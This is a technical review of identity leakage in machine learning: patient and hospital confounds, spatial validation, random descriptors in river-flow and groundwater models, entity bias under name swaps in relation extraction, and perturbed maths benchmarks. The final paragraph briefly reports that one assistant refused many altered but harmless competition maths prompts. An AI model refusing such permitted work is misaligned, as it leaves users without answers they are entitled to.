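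### What a gap can show

A gap between the two splits doesn't show why a model does worse on new entities. The model may have recognised the familiar ones, but the new ones may also differ in ways that affect the prediction. Suppose a disease causes tremor in most patients and slow speech in a few. If a dataset contains only one patient with slow speech, holding that person out leaves no example of this form of the disease in the training data. A model that had learned real signs of illness from everyone else would still misclassify this patient.

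Max Little, who reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, argued in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) that subject-wise validation can make a model look worse than it is, because the training data then lack part of the pattern. He also pointed out that it leaves other confounds in place. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a model can succeed by detecting age, even in people who were not in the training data.

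Saeb and colleagues replied that a diagnostic tool has to work on new patients, so it should be tested on them. They wrote that in a small dataset with a random split, a model could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, held that the intended use should determine the split. A tool for following known patients, for example, should be tested on their later records. A random split suits neither diagnosis nor follow-up, because it lets a model train on other records from the same patient, including ones made after the record it has to predict.

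This shows which score a hospital should look at, but not what the model has learned, so some researchers report both scores. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation* (2021), a study of 24 minipigs, treats the record-wise score as an overestimate and the subject-wise score as an underestimate.

### The subject permutation test

Chaibub Neto and colleagues devised a test that measures recognition separately from the effect of real differences between patients. It works as follows:

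1. Divide the records at random, so that each person has records in both the training and the test data.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people. All records of one person get the same new diagnosis, in both parts of the data.
3. Train a classifier on the training records with the shuffled diagnoses.
4. Score it on the test records against the same shuffled diagnoses.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (1,000 times in the published analysis).

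After the shuffling, the labels have nothing to do with the disease, but a person's identity still predicts their label. If the classifiers score above chance on average, they must have recognised people rather than differences between forms of the disease.

The test's second use is to compare the score for the true diagnoses with the scores for the shuffled ones. If the true score is higher than nearly all of the others, the classifier has also learned something about the disease.

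Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to mPower, a phone-based study of Parkinson's disease. With voice recordings from 22 people, the shuffled scores centred on 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. The score for the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled scores, so the classifier had gained little or nothing from signs of the disease. In a task where 22 people tapped on the screen, the true score was higher than most of the shuffled ones. With 240 speakers, the shuffled scores were lower, as expected if a larger group makes each person harder to recognise. They also saw signs of the problem that Little described, but concluded that it couldn't explain the gap by itself.

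*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (2021) applied the same approach to measurements of children's movements. Classifiers trained to identify the child made no errors, and classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses scored above chance.

A high score on shuffled diagnoses shows that a classifier *can* succeed through recognition. It doesn't prove that the classifier trained on the true diagnoses did so, because that classifier could also have used signs of disease. Comparing the two scores is also less informative when recognition alone gives a nearly perfect score, since a classifier that has also learned the disease can hardly do better.

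In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (Ugail, Wirt and Howard, 2026), the researchers trained a classifier only to recognise 63 people. It gave a perfect score for depression once they looked up the diagnosis of each person it named. A classifier tested on new people still scored 0.939. The recordings therefore contained strong signs of depression that carried over to strangers as well as strong identity information, but only the test on new people revealed those signs.

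The permutation test also requires each person to have a single label, so it can't be applied directly to seizures or to a disease whose severity changes over time.

### New hospitals

When data are split by patient, the training and test sets can still share hospitals. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and 300 from the first show pneumonia, compared with 30 from the second. A network that recognises the hospital and ranks every image from the first above every image from the second would have an AUC of about 0.74. Testing it on new patients from the same two hospitals would not expose the problem. At a third hospital, its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

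*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. A network trained on images from two of them scored 0.931 on new images from the same two and 0.815 on images from the third. Networks also identified which of the two hospital systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. When the researchers selected training images so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the score rose at those two hospitals but not at the third.

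In a more extreme case, many research groups doing early work on COVID-19 took their images of infected patients from one collection and the rest from another, so an image's source completely determined its label. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray*, a 2021 study from Lombardy, notes that most published papers had used X-rays of children aged one to five for the patients without COVID-19. A network could do well on such data by telling children from adults. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in 2021 that networks for detecting COVID-19 relied on features such as text markers at the edges of the images, and that the networks performed much worse at other hospitals.

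These experiments are several years old and their networks are obsolete, but the problem came from how people had assembled the data, which a better network doesn't change. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found a recent example in a public dataset on gene activity in the blood of 59 people. The dataset had only one sample per person, so no model could gain from recognising individuals. But the file names showed two recruitment groups. One had 18 patients with Parkinson's disease and 18 healthy people, and the other had 22 patients and one healthy person.

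A model that could tell the groups apart would therefore have had a clue to the diagnosis. To check whether the blood data made this possible, the researchers had a model identify the recruitment group using patients only, so that differences between sick and healthy people couldn't help. It scored 0.906. They then tested diagnosis within the balanced group of 36, where recruitment gave no clue, and the score was 0.838. That figure is uncertain with so few people, but it suggests that the blood data also contain real signs of the disease.

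*Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (2017) adapts the permutation test to hospitals by shuffling labels only among people from the same site. Each site keeps its own distribution of labels, so recognising the site is as useful as before, but the rest of the image no longer predicts anything. If the model scores no better with the true labels than with the shuffled ones, it has probably learned little beyond the site.

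The simplest check is to test a model at a hospital that supplied no training data. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024) observes that developers often skip this and take their test images from the same source as their training images. Young and colleagues found that only 15.9% of the Alzheimer's studies had used an outside dataset.

### New places

Scientists who map vegetation or soil usually measure a limited number of sites and train a model to predict the rest of the map from satellite images and other data. Many also give the model each site's coordinates, which often predict well because nearby places tend to be similar. But coordinates also identify each site, so a model can use them to memorize the values measured there.

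Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Importance of spatial predictor variable selection in machine learning applications*, examined this in two case studies, one on land cover and one on leaf area. Their models were random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each tree can use coordinates to cut the map into rectangles and assign each rectangle the value measured inside it. This reproduces the known sites almost perfectly but spreads their values over ground that nobody has measured. The models with coordinates failed in this way, and the errors appeared as artificial patterns on the finished maps.

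They recommend **spatial cross-validation**, which holds out whole areas instead of single points. A random split leaves a training point close to almost every test point, so a model can do well by copying values from nearby training points. They also recommend keeping only the inputs that improve predictions in the held-out areas, which can automatically remove coordinates when they make those predictions worse.

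Other researchers object that spatial cross-validation can be too pessimistic. If a region has a sample at every corner of a one-kilometre grid, no point is more than about 700 metres from a sample, so copying from neighbours may work very well. Holding out a block 50 kilometres wide would require predictions up to 25 kilometres from the nearest sample, which nobody needs for this map. Wadoux and colleagues made a similar argument in 2021 and recommended testing maps at locations drawn at random from the whole area.

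The opposite problem arises when samples come from three valleys and the map covers a country. A random split then tests predictions a few hundred metres from known sites, while most of the map lies much farther away. *Navigating challenges in spatial machine learning* (2026) recommends adapting cross-validation to the area the model has to predict, for example by choosing test points whose distances from the training data resemble those of the unsampled parts of the map. This is close to Varoquaux's position on patients, and it means neither kind of split is right for every map.

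On the densely sampled grid, coordinates may be a good input, and a random split may give a fair estimate of the map's accuracy. But that accuracy would not show the model had learned why one place has more vegetation than another. Like the numbers learned for each river basin, values stored for each location would be out of date after a forest fire.

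## Replacing descriptions with random numbers in river-flow models

Coordinates contain no information about soil or rock, so a map model can use them only to identify where a site is. River-flow models receive more informative inputs, such as measurements of the soil, slope and forest around each river. Researchers have tested whether networks use the physical information in these measurements by replacing the measurements with random numbers, running the models on rivers that were not in the training data, and changing single values to see how the predictions respond.

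### Weather, descriptions and the score

A river's basin is the land that drains into it above a given point, often a gauge that measures the flow. Hydrologists use models to predict that flow from the weather. Because basins respond differently to the same rain, these models usually take fixed descriptions of the basin as input along with the daily weather.

Most of the studies in this section used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the weather day by day and updates a set of memory cells. The cells let it track slow processes, such as snow that falls in January and melts in April. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* gave one LSTM five weather variables and 27 descriptions for each of 531 US basins. Traditional models are usually most accurate when hydrologists adjust them to a single river, but this network outperformed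 several such models while covering all the basins at once. The obvious explanation was that it had learned how soil and terrain affect a river's response to weather, and had applied this knowledge across similar basins.

The paper's "entity-aware" version gives the descriptions a role of their own. Each day, the network updates its memory *c* by

*c*<sub>t</sub> = *f*<sub>t</sub> · *c*<sub>t−1</sub> + *i* · *g*<sub>t</sub>,

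where *g*<sub>t</sub> is new information from the weather and *f*<sub>t</sub> sets how much of the old memory to keep. The factor *i* has a value between 0 and 1 for each memory cell. It depends only on the basin's descriptions, so it determines which cells that basin uses. Basins with similar values of *i* were largely ones that hydrologists would expect to behave alike. But *i* changes smoothly with the descriptions, so similar basins would get similar values in any case. The paper also tested the network only on new years in the same basins, where it could have used the 27 values as a tag.

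The usual score in this field is the **Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency** (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ(*Q*<sub>t</sub> − *q*<sub>t</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / Σ(*Q*<sub>t</sub> − *M*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *Q*<sub>t</sub> is the measured flow on day *t*, *q*<sub>t</sub> the predicted flow, and *M* the average measured flow. If a river's flow is 2, 4 and 6 on three days and the model predicts 3, 4 and 5, the squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average to 8, so the NSE is 0.75. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. There is no lower limit, so a few badly predicted rivers can ruin a mean, and researchers usually report the median basin.

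### Random numbers in known basins

Li, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022), in *Regionalization in a global hydrologic deep learning model*, replaced each basin's physical descriptions with a vector of random values. On gauged basins, which have flow records to train on, the network was about as accurate as one given the real descriptions. This held with less training data and with other kinds of network. Long random vectors improved the predictions when the real descriptions were uncertain or incomplete.

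Random values can work because each basin keeps its own vector, so the network can store a rule for that basin. The model of Shalev and colleagues did much the same with learned numbers. Longer vectors make basins easier to tell apart. If the values come from a normal distribution with mean zero, the cosine similarity of two vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) typically differs from zero by about 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of values. This is 0.19 for 27 values and 0.06 for 256.

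*Learning Generative Models for Lumped Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (2023) replaced physical descriptions of more than 3,000 basins worldwide with a few numbers inferred from each basin's weather and flow records. Its model was about as accurate as other deep learning models. In *Better data or better architecture?*, Heudorfer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain that such substitutes are enough because a basin's weather and flow records together already contain the information about how it turns rain into flow. A description can therefore add something only when the flow record is missing.

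In a study of groundwater, random numbers did surprisingly well even without such records. Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2024), in *On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models*, predicted weekly water levels in 108 German wells. One version of their network received 18 descriptions of each well's surroundings, such as soil and land cover, and another received nine statistics of the well's past levels. Two more versions received random digits, one with 9 per well and the other with 18. Nine digits allow a billion combinations, so each well almost certainly had a unique code.

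On wells from the training data, both networks with real descriptions had a mean NSE of 0.82, and the network with random digits did almost as well. On unseen wells, the network with environmental descriptions scored 0.675 and the one with statistical descriptions scored 0.691. The network with random digits again did about as well, and a network with no descriptions did best.

For one well, every network with descriptions or random digits scored above 0.8 when the well was in the training data, while the network without either scored 0.169. When the researchers left that well out of training, all the networks made similar predictions. Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda concluded that their networks used the descriptions only as unique identifiers. They suspected that 108 wells were too few for the networks to learn more.

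### Physical descriptions in unseen basins

Heudorfer and colleagues repeated the comparison with a standard LSTM and the 531 US basins, but without random numbers. All three variants of their model received 15 daily weather inputs, five from each of three data sources. The first variant also received the 27 physical descriptions. The second instead received 30 statistics, the mean and standard deviation of each weather input, and the third received only the weather. They trained the networks on 1999–2008 and tested them on 1989–1999. In one experiment, the training data included all the basins. In the other, they used an entity-wise split, holding out each fifth of the basins in turn for testing.

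In known basins, the network with physical descriptions matched the best published model, which has a median NSE of 0.797 when scored in a comparable way. In unseen basins, the three variants scored from 0.639 with no descriptions to 0.690 with physical descriptions. The network without descriptions did about as well in unseen basins as in known ones, so the physical descriptions seem to add roughly 0.15 to the score in known basins and 0.05 in unseen ones. Heudorfer and colleagues infer that most of the advantage in known basins comes from recognising each basin's exact combination of values.

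The remaining 0.05 in NSE is still useful because it cuts the squared error by about one-seventh, from 36.1% of the variation in flow (at an NSE of 0.639) to 31.0% (at 0.690).

The 30 weather statistics did nearly as well as the physical descriptions, although they come entirely from data the network already receives. They may still give it useful physical information, because it reads only one year of weather at a time and long-term averages indicate the basin's climate. But the result suggests that the data on soil, terrain and vegetation added little beyond the climate statistics.

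### The forest test

Better predictions in unseen basins don't show that a network treats the descriptions as causes. The forest test mentioned earlier addresses this more directly. Heudorfer and colleagues chose 63 basins where clearing the forest would very probably increase the flow. They halved the forest cover, lowered the maximum leaf area and green vegetation by 18%, and left the weather and the trained networks unchanged. No network had trained on the basins it made predictions for.

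The predicted flow rose by a statistically significant 6.9% overall, but it fell in 43% of the basins (about 27 of the 63). The field experiments the researchers cite had never recorded a fall. Only two of the five training runs showed a significant rise on their own. The researchers had also expected such drastic clearing to change the rivers' behaviour much more.

The networks evidently used the forest values, but often got the direction of the effect wrong. One possible reason is that each basin has a single fixed value for forest cover, so the training data never include the same basin before and after clearing. A network can only compare forested basins with bare ones, which also differ in climate, slope and soil. If forests tend to grow where the ground stays wet, the network may associate more forest with more flow. That association could improve predictions for an unseen basin but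 still produce wrong predictions of how flow changes when someone cuts down the trees.

### Random numbers in unseen basins

Degenne, Bourgin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Temporal and Spatial Transferability of a Water Balance Model*, tried random numbers in both known and unseen basins, using data from 3,044 basins in eight countries. Their model is a hybrid, in which a neural network takes 26 descriptions of a basin and produces the four coefficients *a*, *b*, *c* and *m* of a simple equation for annual flow:

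*Q* = *a* · Δ*P* + *b* · Δ*E* + *c* · Δ*S* + *m* · *Q*<sub>0</sub>.

Here Δ*P* is the difference between the year's precipitation and the basin's average. Δ*E* is the same difference for potential evaporation, the amount that would evaporate if water were unlimited. Δ*S* is how far the overlap in timing between precipitation and potential evaporation departs from its average. *Q*<sub>0</sub> is an estimate of the basin's average flow, calculated from long-term precipitation and potential evaporation.

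The researchers then replaced the descriptions with random vectors. Scores dropped only slightly for new years in known basins, mostly where the predictions were already poor, but they dropped sharply in unseen basins. The network could not interpret an unfamiliar random vector, so it produced nearly the same coefficients for every basin. The real descriptions did better in unseen basins. The part of the model that predicts year-to-year changes carried over well, but the estimate of average flow became much less accurate.

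Random numbers worked well for gauged basins in both Li and colleagues' study and Degenne and colleagues' study. They can't help any type of network in a new basin, because they contain no information about it. When Degenne and colleagues suggest that hybrid models may depend on physical descriptions in a way that purely data-driven ones don't, they are comparing their own result for new basins with Li and colleagues' result for gauged ones. The word "regionalization" may have caused the confusion, because Li and colleagues use it for a single model that shares information among gauged basins, while Degenne and colleagues use it for predictions in new ones.

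The groundwater study is a better contrast, because its real descriptions did no better than random digits in unseen wells. The number of entities may explain part of the difference, since the groundwater network learned from fewer than 100 wells in each round, while the hybrid model learned from more than 1,800 basins. The studies also differ in subject, time scale and model design, so we can't tell from them which of these differences mattered.

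### The case for keeping the descriptions

An earlier version of the 2025 paper was titled *Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Have Not Yet Achieved Entity Awareness*, which became a question in the published version. Heudorfer and colleagues describe the scores of 0.639 to 0.690 in unseen basins as remarkably high. They advise practitioners to keep using all 27 descriptions because these give the best predictions in both known and unseen basins. They also take the small advantage in unseen basins and the average rise in the forest test as signs that the models make some physical use of the descriptions.

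Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Mechanism of Better Predictions of Regional LSTM Models*, argue that descriptions play a larger role. They used spatial cross-validation, dividing 363 US basins into seven regions and holding out one region at a time, which is a harder test than holding out scattered basins. Descriptions raised the median NSE from 0.568 to 0.599.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues sorted the basins by how rain reaches the river, for example over the surface or through groundwater, and trained a separate network for each group without descriptions. These networks reached 0.616. Basins that gained more from the descriptions also tended to gain more from the grouping, with a correlation of 0.61. They conclude that the network can infer from a basin's descriptions how it produces flow.

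The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because both gains are differences from the same baseline network's score. If that network does badly in a basin, both gains look large. If the three scores for a basin varied independently and by the same amount, the shared baseline alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. The descriptions also helped in only 192 of the 363 basins, barely more than half. When the researchers grouped basins by their descriptions instead, the median was 0.570, hardly better than with no grouping.

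### One description, two uses

A network can use the same descriptions to identify basins it was trained on and to get physical information about basins it has never seen. For an unseen basin, its prediction depends on what it learned from basins with similar values. This works when basins with similar values respond similarly to rain, which is partly true when the values describe soil and slope but not when they are random numbers.

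Research on better descriptions fits this account. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried AlphaEarth, a set of numbers that another neural network extracted from satellite images and other data. In 531 known basins, these numbers gave a median NSE of 0.779, compared with 0.781 for the standard descriptions. On unseen basins, adding satellite-based numbers to the standard descriptions raised the median from 0.683 to 0.720, a benefit that the test on known basins couldn't have revealed.

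Heudorfer and colleagues (2026) replaced the standard descriptions with AlphaEarth, terrain, weather statistics and coordinates. They left out soil and geology because the available maps rely heavily on expert judgement. The score in unseen basins still rose from 0.696 to 0.718, although the improvement was significant only at the 90% level. Also changing the network's architecture added less than 0.01 to the score.

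| Median NSE in unseen basins | No descriptions | Standard descriptions | With satellite-based numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (whole US regions) | 0.568 | 0.599 | not tested |
| Heudorfer and colleagues, 2025 (scattered US basins) | 0.639 | 0.690 | not tested |
| Heudorfer and colleagues, 2026 (scattered US basins) | 0.634 | 0.696 | 0.718 |
| Liu and colleagues (3,434 basins worldwide) | not reported | 0.683 | 0.720 |

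In *Basin2Vec*, Talha, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a much larger difference between the two settings. They trained a network to condense maps of each basin's climate and terrain into a short vector, without using flow records. In known basins, these vectors improved predictions by up to 8.3% on average over other descriptions. In unseen basins, their median score was 3.5 times that of the best alternative. That multiple is so large partly because the best alternative scored poorly. If the score has a maximum of 1, as the NSE does, the best alternative can't have scored above 0.29, far below the scores in the table.

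## Swapping names in text, mathematics and code

In text, an experimenter can replace a name directly, whereas hydrologists can't give a basin a new identity without changing the soil and slope values that describe it. Researchers have used name swaps to test whether language models rely on what a sentence states or on the names in it, and whether a model's judgement of a text changes with the author's name. The effects are largest in small models trained for a single task. Recent models do better, at least in mathematics.

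### Names without the sentence

**Relation extraction** is the task of identifying how two people or things named in a sentence are related. "Mary gave birth to Jerry" describes a parent and a child, whatever their names are. In TACRED, a widely used dataset of 106,264 examples, a model chooses among 42 options, such as employer, place of birth or "no relation".

Almost 80% of the examples have no relation, so a model could get high accuracy by always answering "no relation". Researchers therefore use the F1 score, *F*1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the percentage of the model's reported relations that are correct and *R* is the percentage of the real relations that it finds. A model that never reports a relation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100.

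In *Learning from Context or Names?*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) measured how much the names alone reveal. They trained and tested BERT, a language model with about 110 million adjustable numbers, on three versions of TACRED: one with whole sentences, one with the names masked, and one with only the two names. The last is a **names-only baseline**.

| What BERT received | F1, all training data | F1, 1% of training data |
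|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 68.3 | 21.1 |
| Sentence with names masked | 57.0 | 16.7 |
| Names only | 46.6 | 22.0 |

Given only the names, BERT still reached two-thirds of the score it got with whole sentences. With only about 680 training examples, it did as well on the names alone as on whole sentences, so it had apparently learned little from the wording. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020), a review of the field, also reports cases in which models did better with names alone than with sentences whose names were masked.

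Some of this information is legitimate. A name usually reveals whether it belongs to a person, a company or a city, and a city can't be anyone's employee. When Peng and colleagues replaced each name with its type, BERT scored 68.6, no worse than with the real names. The real names sometimes misled BERT. In one example, a woman was born in Washington state, but BERT answered that she lived there. Washington had appeared in the training data only as a place of residence.

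Like the test with shuffled diagnoses, a names-only baseline can't show whether a model trained on whole sentences relies on the names. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) came closer to answering this in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* They took such a model, masked every word except the names, and compared its new answers with its original ones. When the original answer was a job title, an employer or an origin, the model gave the same answer more than half the time. Researchers call excessive reliance on names **entity bias**.

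The dataset makes this easy to learn. Wang, Hooi and colleagues counted only 420 different subjects in TACRED's 15,509 test sentences (*How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, 2023). One company, ShopperTrak, was the subject of 270 of them. If the training data are similar, they have few entities and many records of each, which favours memorisation.

### Replacing the names

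The same team ran an identity swap on TACRED. They collected the names of about 902,000 people and 25,000 organisations from Wikipedia and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on the test sentences and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Replace the people and organisations in these sentences with random ones of the same type.
3. Run the model again, and repeat the replacement wherever the answer is still correct, up to 200 times.

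The F1 scores of two of the best models at the time fell sharply: LUKE's from 72.7 to 45.0, and IRE's from 74.6 to 49.3. The paper describes the drops as 30% to 50%, a range that later work often quotes.

These figures describe a worst case, because the procedure keeps searching until it finds a name that causes an error. Suppose a model handles 99% of all possible names correctly in a given sentence. The chance that it handles 200 independently drawn names correctly is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%, so the search would usually find a name that makes it fail. The fall in F1 therefore doesn't measure how often an ordinary change of name would cause an error.

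Other tests on TACRED suggest that the usual effect is smaller. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) tested RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on the renamed sentences from this project. Its score fell from 71.1 to 62.3. The drop was probably smaller because nobody had searched for names that would mislead RoBERTa in particular. In *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) found that a large version of LUKE fell from 71.1 to 63.8. The same model lost 5.1 points on biomedical text and only 1.6 on financial text, so the size of the effect also depends on the kind of text.

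Reading comprehension, in which a model answers questions about a passage, gives similar results. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) tested three kinds of model on five datasets, and all made more errors after renaming. Accuracy fell most on datasets built automatically by matching known answers to passages. In such data the passage may not support the answer, so a model may learn to answer from the names instead. SpanBERT was more robust to renaming than RoBERTa, although the two were about equally accurate on the original passages.

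In *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Siro and Ajayi (2023) replaced the names in a reading test with African ones. Large models performed better than small ones on the new names, and the names of people were the hardest for the models to handle.

### Information lost in the swap

A fall in the score is evidence of a shortcut only if the altered sentence still contains the answer. One TACRED sentence describes Assaf Ramon as the son of Israel's first astronaut, Ilan Ramon. After the researchers gave the two men unrelated names, LUKE no longer detected a relation between them. The new sentence still contained the words "the son of", so a careful reader could have identified the relation, even though the men no longer shared a surname and the sentence was now false, since no one with the new name was Israel's first astronaut.

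Masking names can also remove information needed to identify the relation. Peng and colleagues examined a sample of the errors that BERT made only when the names were masked. In 42% of them, the sentence still expressed the relation clearly. In 31%, even a person would have struggled to identify it, and in 27% the sentence had become ambiguous, for instance because the reader could no longer tell a country from a state. More than half of the sampled errors therefore reflect lost information.

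GPT-3.5, a larger language model from 2022, had the same problem. When Wang, Mo and colleagues replaced names in its questions with empty placeholders, its F1 score was 37.9, compared with 71.8 when the prompt described each placeholder by listing the original name and two similar ones. The model needed some information about what kind of thing each placeholder stood for.

He, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, designed a swap test with several controls. They replaced each name with another of the same type to make several versions of every sentence. They chose the names with the help of a separate network, given only the names, so that the replacements gave little indication of the relation. They then used GPT-2, an older language model, to select the version that read most naturally. They also kept the proportion of each relation the same as in the original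 data, because earlier tests had removed many of the "no relation" examples, and a model can score higher on such a test just by reporting relations more readily.

LUKE still fell from 70.8 to 44.4 and IRE from 71.3 to 50.9. The team then retrained both models on the original training sentences plus renamed copies, with a penalty when predictions for the two versions differed. They also gave less weight to examples that the names made easy. After this, IRE scored 72.0 on the original sentences and 70.0 on the renamed ones. This is the best evidence that the renamed sentences still contained the information needed to identify the relations. Retraining may also have accustomed the model to unusual combinations of names, but that couldn't have helped if the sentences no longer expressed the relations.

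| Test on TACRED | Model | F1, original names | F1, new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Hooi and colleagues (repeated search) | LUKE | 72.7 | 45.0 |
| He and colleagues (controls for naturalness and balance) | LUKE | 70.8 | 44.4 |
| He and colleagues, after retraining | LUKE | 69.9 | 62.4 |
| Mensah and colleagues | LUKE (large) | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| Wang, Mo and colleagues | RoBERTa | 71.1 | 62.3 |

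### A causal account and two remedies

Wang, Mo and colleagues describe entity bias with three variables: the text *X*, the names *E* and the answer *Y*. The text and the names both influence the model's answer, and they are correlated in the training data because people who write about Bill Gates and Microsoft often mention that he founded it. A model may therefore answer "founder" when a sentence describes Gates visiting a Microsoft building.

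To isolate the effect of the text, one would break the link between text and names:

*P*(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ<sub>E</sub> *P*(*Y* | *X*, *E*) · *P*(*E*).

The term do(*X*) means that an experimenter sets the text, regardless of which names would normally accompany it. The formula averages the model's predictions for the same text over every possible set of names, weighting each set by how common it is overall, not by how often it occurs with this text. Nobody can run a model on every possible name, so practical remedies approximate the average.

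The remedy of Wang, Chen and colleagues subtracts the names-only prediction. It needs no retraining. A trained model produces a score for every relation, and the method computes

*Y*<sub>final</sub> = *Y*<sub>full</sub> − λ<sub>1</sub>*Y*<sub>names</sub> − λ<sub>2</sub>*Y*<sub>blank</sub>,

where *Y*<sub>full</sub> is the set of scores for the whole sentence, *Y*<sub>names</sub> the scores with only the names visible, and *Y*<sub>blank</sub> the scores with everything masked. The last term corrects for a general preference for common relations. The researchers choose the weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> on separate validation data.

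Suppose a sentence states that someone works at Duke University. The model gives "attended this school" a score of 5 and "works for" a score of 4. With only the names visible, the scores are 3 and 1. If λ<sub>1</sub> = 1 and the blank term is zero, the final scores are 2 and 3, and the model correctly picks "works for".

On TACRED, this raised LUKE's score from 58.8 to 61.7, measured by a version of F1 that gives every relation equal weight. On a harder set of examples, the score rose from 51.9 to 69.3. But the researchers had selected those examples because the names suggested a wrong answer, so subtracting the names-only prediction was bound to push the model away from an error. In later tests with new names, the same method raised LUKE's score by 16.7 points in work by Wang, Hooi and colleagues and by 3.5 points in work by He and colleagues, but it lowered RoBERTa's score by 1.1 points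 in work by Wang, Mo and colleagues. The last team points out that it had tuned the weights on data with the original names, where the names still helped.

Wang, Mo and colleagues prefer to alter the name before the network processes it. A language model represents each word or part of a word by an embedding, a list of numbers treated as a point in space, and similar names tend to lie close together. Their method finds the three nearest neighbours of each part of a name and draws the smallest region containing all four points. During training it replaces the embedding with a random point from the region, and during testing it uses the centre. The centre of a region around Bill Gates, Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos still indicates a person, and probably a businessman, but is less closely tied to Microsoft.

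This raised RoBERTa's score on renamed sentences by 5.7 points, from 62.3 to 68.0. In reading comprehension, the share of exactly correct answers from SpanBERT rose by 9.1 points, from 63.1% to 72.2%. On the original data, RoBERTa's score fell from 71.1 to 70.8, which could be noise, while SpanBERT's fell more clearly, by 2.1 points, from 79.1% to 77.0%. Some loss is expected because the original names do help predict answers in data where the same names recur. Larger regions also reduced performance on the original data, because the centre retained less information about the name.

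Much of the gain in reading comprehension came from a simpler step, training on passages with randomly substituted answers. This brought SpanBERT to 70.8% on the renamed passages. The researchers then applied their method, which added the last 1.4 points.

### Names and numbers in mathematics problems

Names can be swapped more cleanly in mathematics problems, because changing the name of the person who buys the apples doesn't change the answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, into templates. They generated 50 variants of each problem and tested 25 models. In some experiments they changed only names, including those of places, foods and currencies, and in others only numbers.

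Changing the names in a problem is an identity swap, while changing the numbers is closer to a mechanism change. When only the names changed, scores stayed close to those on the original problems. Scores fell further and varied more when only the numbers changed, and most of all when both changed.

When both names and numbers changed, Gemma2-9b, a small open model, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, went from 95.0% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate solutions seen in training instead of reasoning. They were also worried that scores varied when only names changed, which they wouldn't expect of a pupil who understands the mathematics. But a pupil who makes occasional slips would show some variation too. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of about 4 points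 by chance, compared with the 3 points observed for Gemma2-9b.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the open models again. They treated the 50 variants of each problem as related, because a model that does badly on one will probably do badly on the others. The 5,000 variants therefore provide less evidence than 5,000 separate problems would. With this correction, the performance of only 8 of the 20 models changed significantly. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results would also lose significance under different statistical assumptions. But a test on only 100 underlying problems could miss a modest effect.

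The re-evaluation also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, so that 20 and 300 give 1.3 + 2.5 = 3.8. When they accounted for this measure, the effect of the variants was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Some errors that had looked like failures of reasoning may therefore have been arithmetic errors. In five of the eight models, the effect was also no longer significant under any of the four alternative prompts the team tried.

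Changing a name may also make it harder for a weak model to track which quantity belongs to whom, a process that researchers can study inside the network. This failure would differ from recalling a memorised solution, though researchers could not tell the two apart from the score alone.

### Newer models

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the same 100 problems. Changes in format and wording had little effect on the stronger models it tested, but the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini still performed poorly when the prompt contained irrelevant or very long material. This weakness has more to do with distraction than identity, and it also affected stronger models in 2024. In one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' tests, adding an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, cut the score of OpenAI's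 o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%.

School problems are now too easy to reveal much about the best models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used problems from AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, and altered their text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. One alteration wrapped ordinary words in invented labels, so that *p* became "3(*p*)", and explained each label in the prompt. Others reversed words or wrote the problem in a zigzag. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely withstood the changes, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the altered prompts. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Most of the changes test whether a model can decode strange text, so an open model's failure on them doesn't imply that it relies on familiar names.

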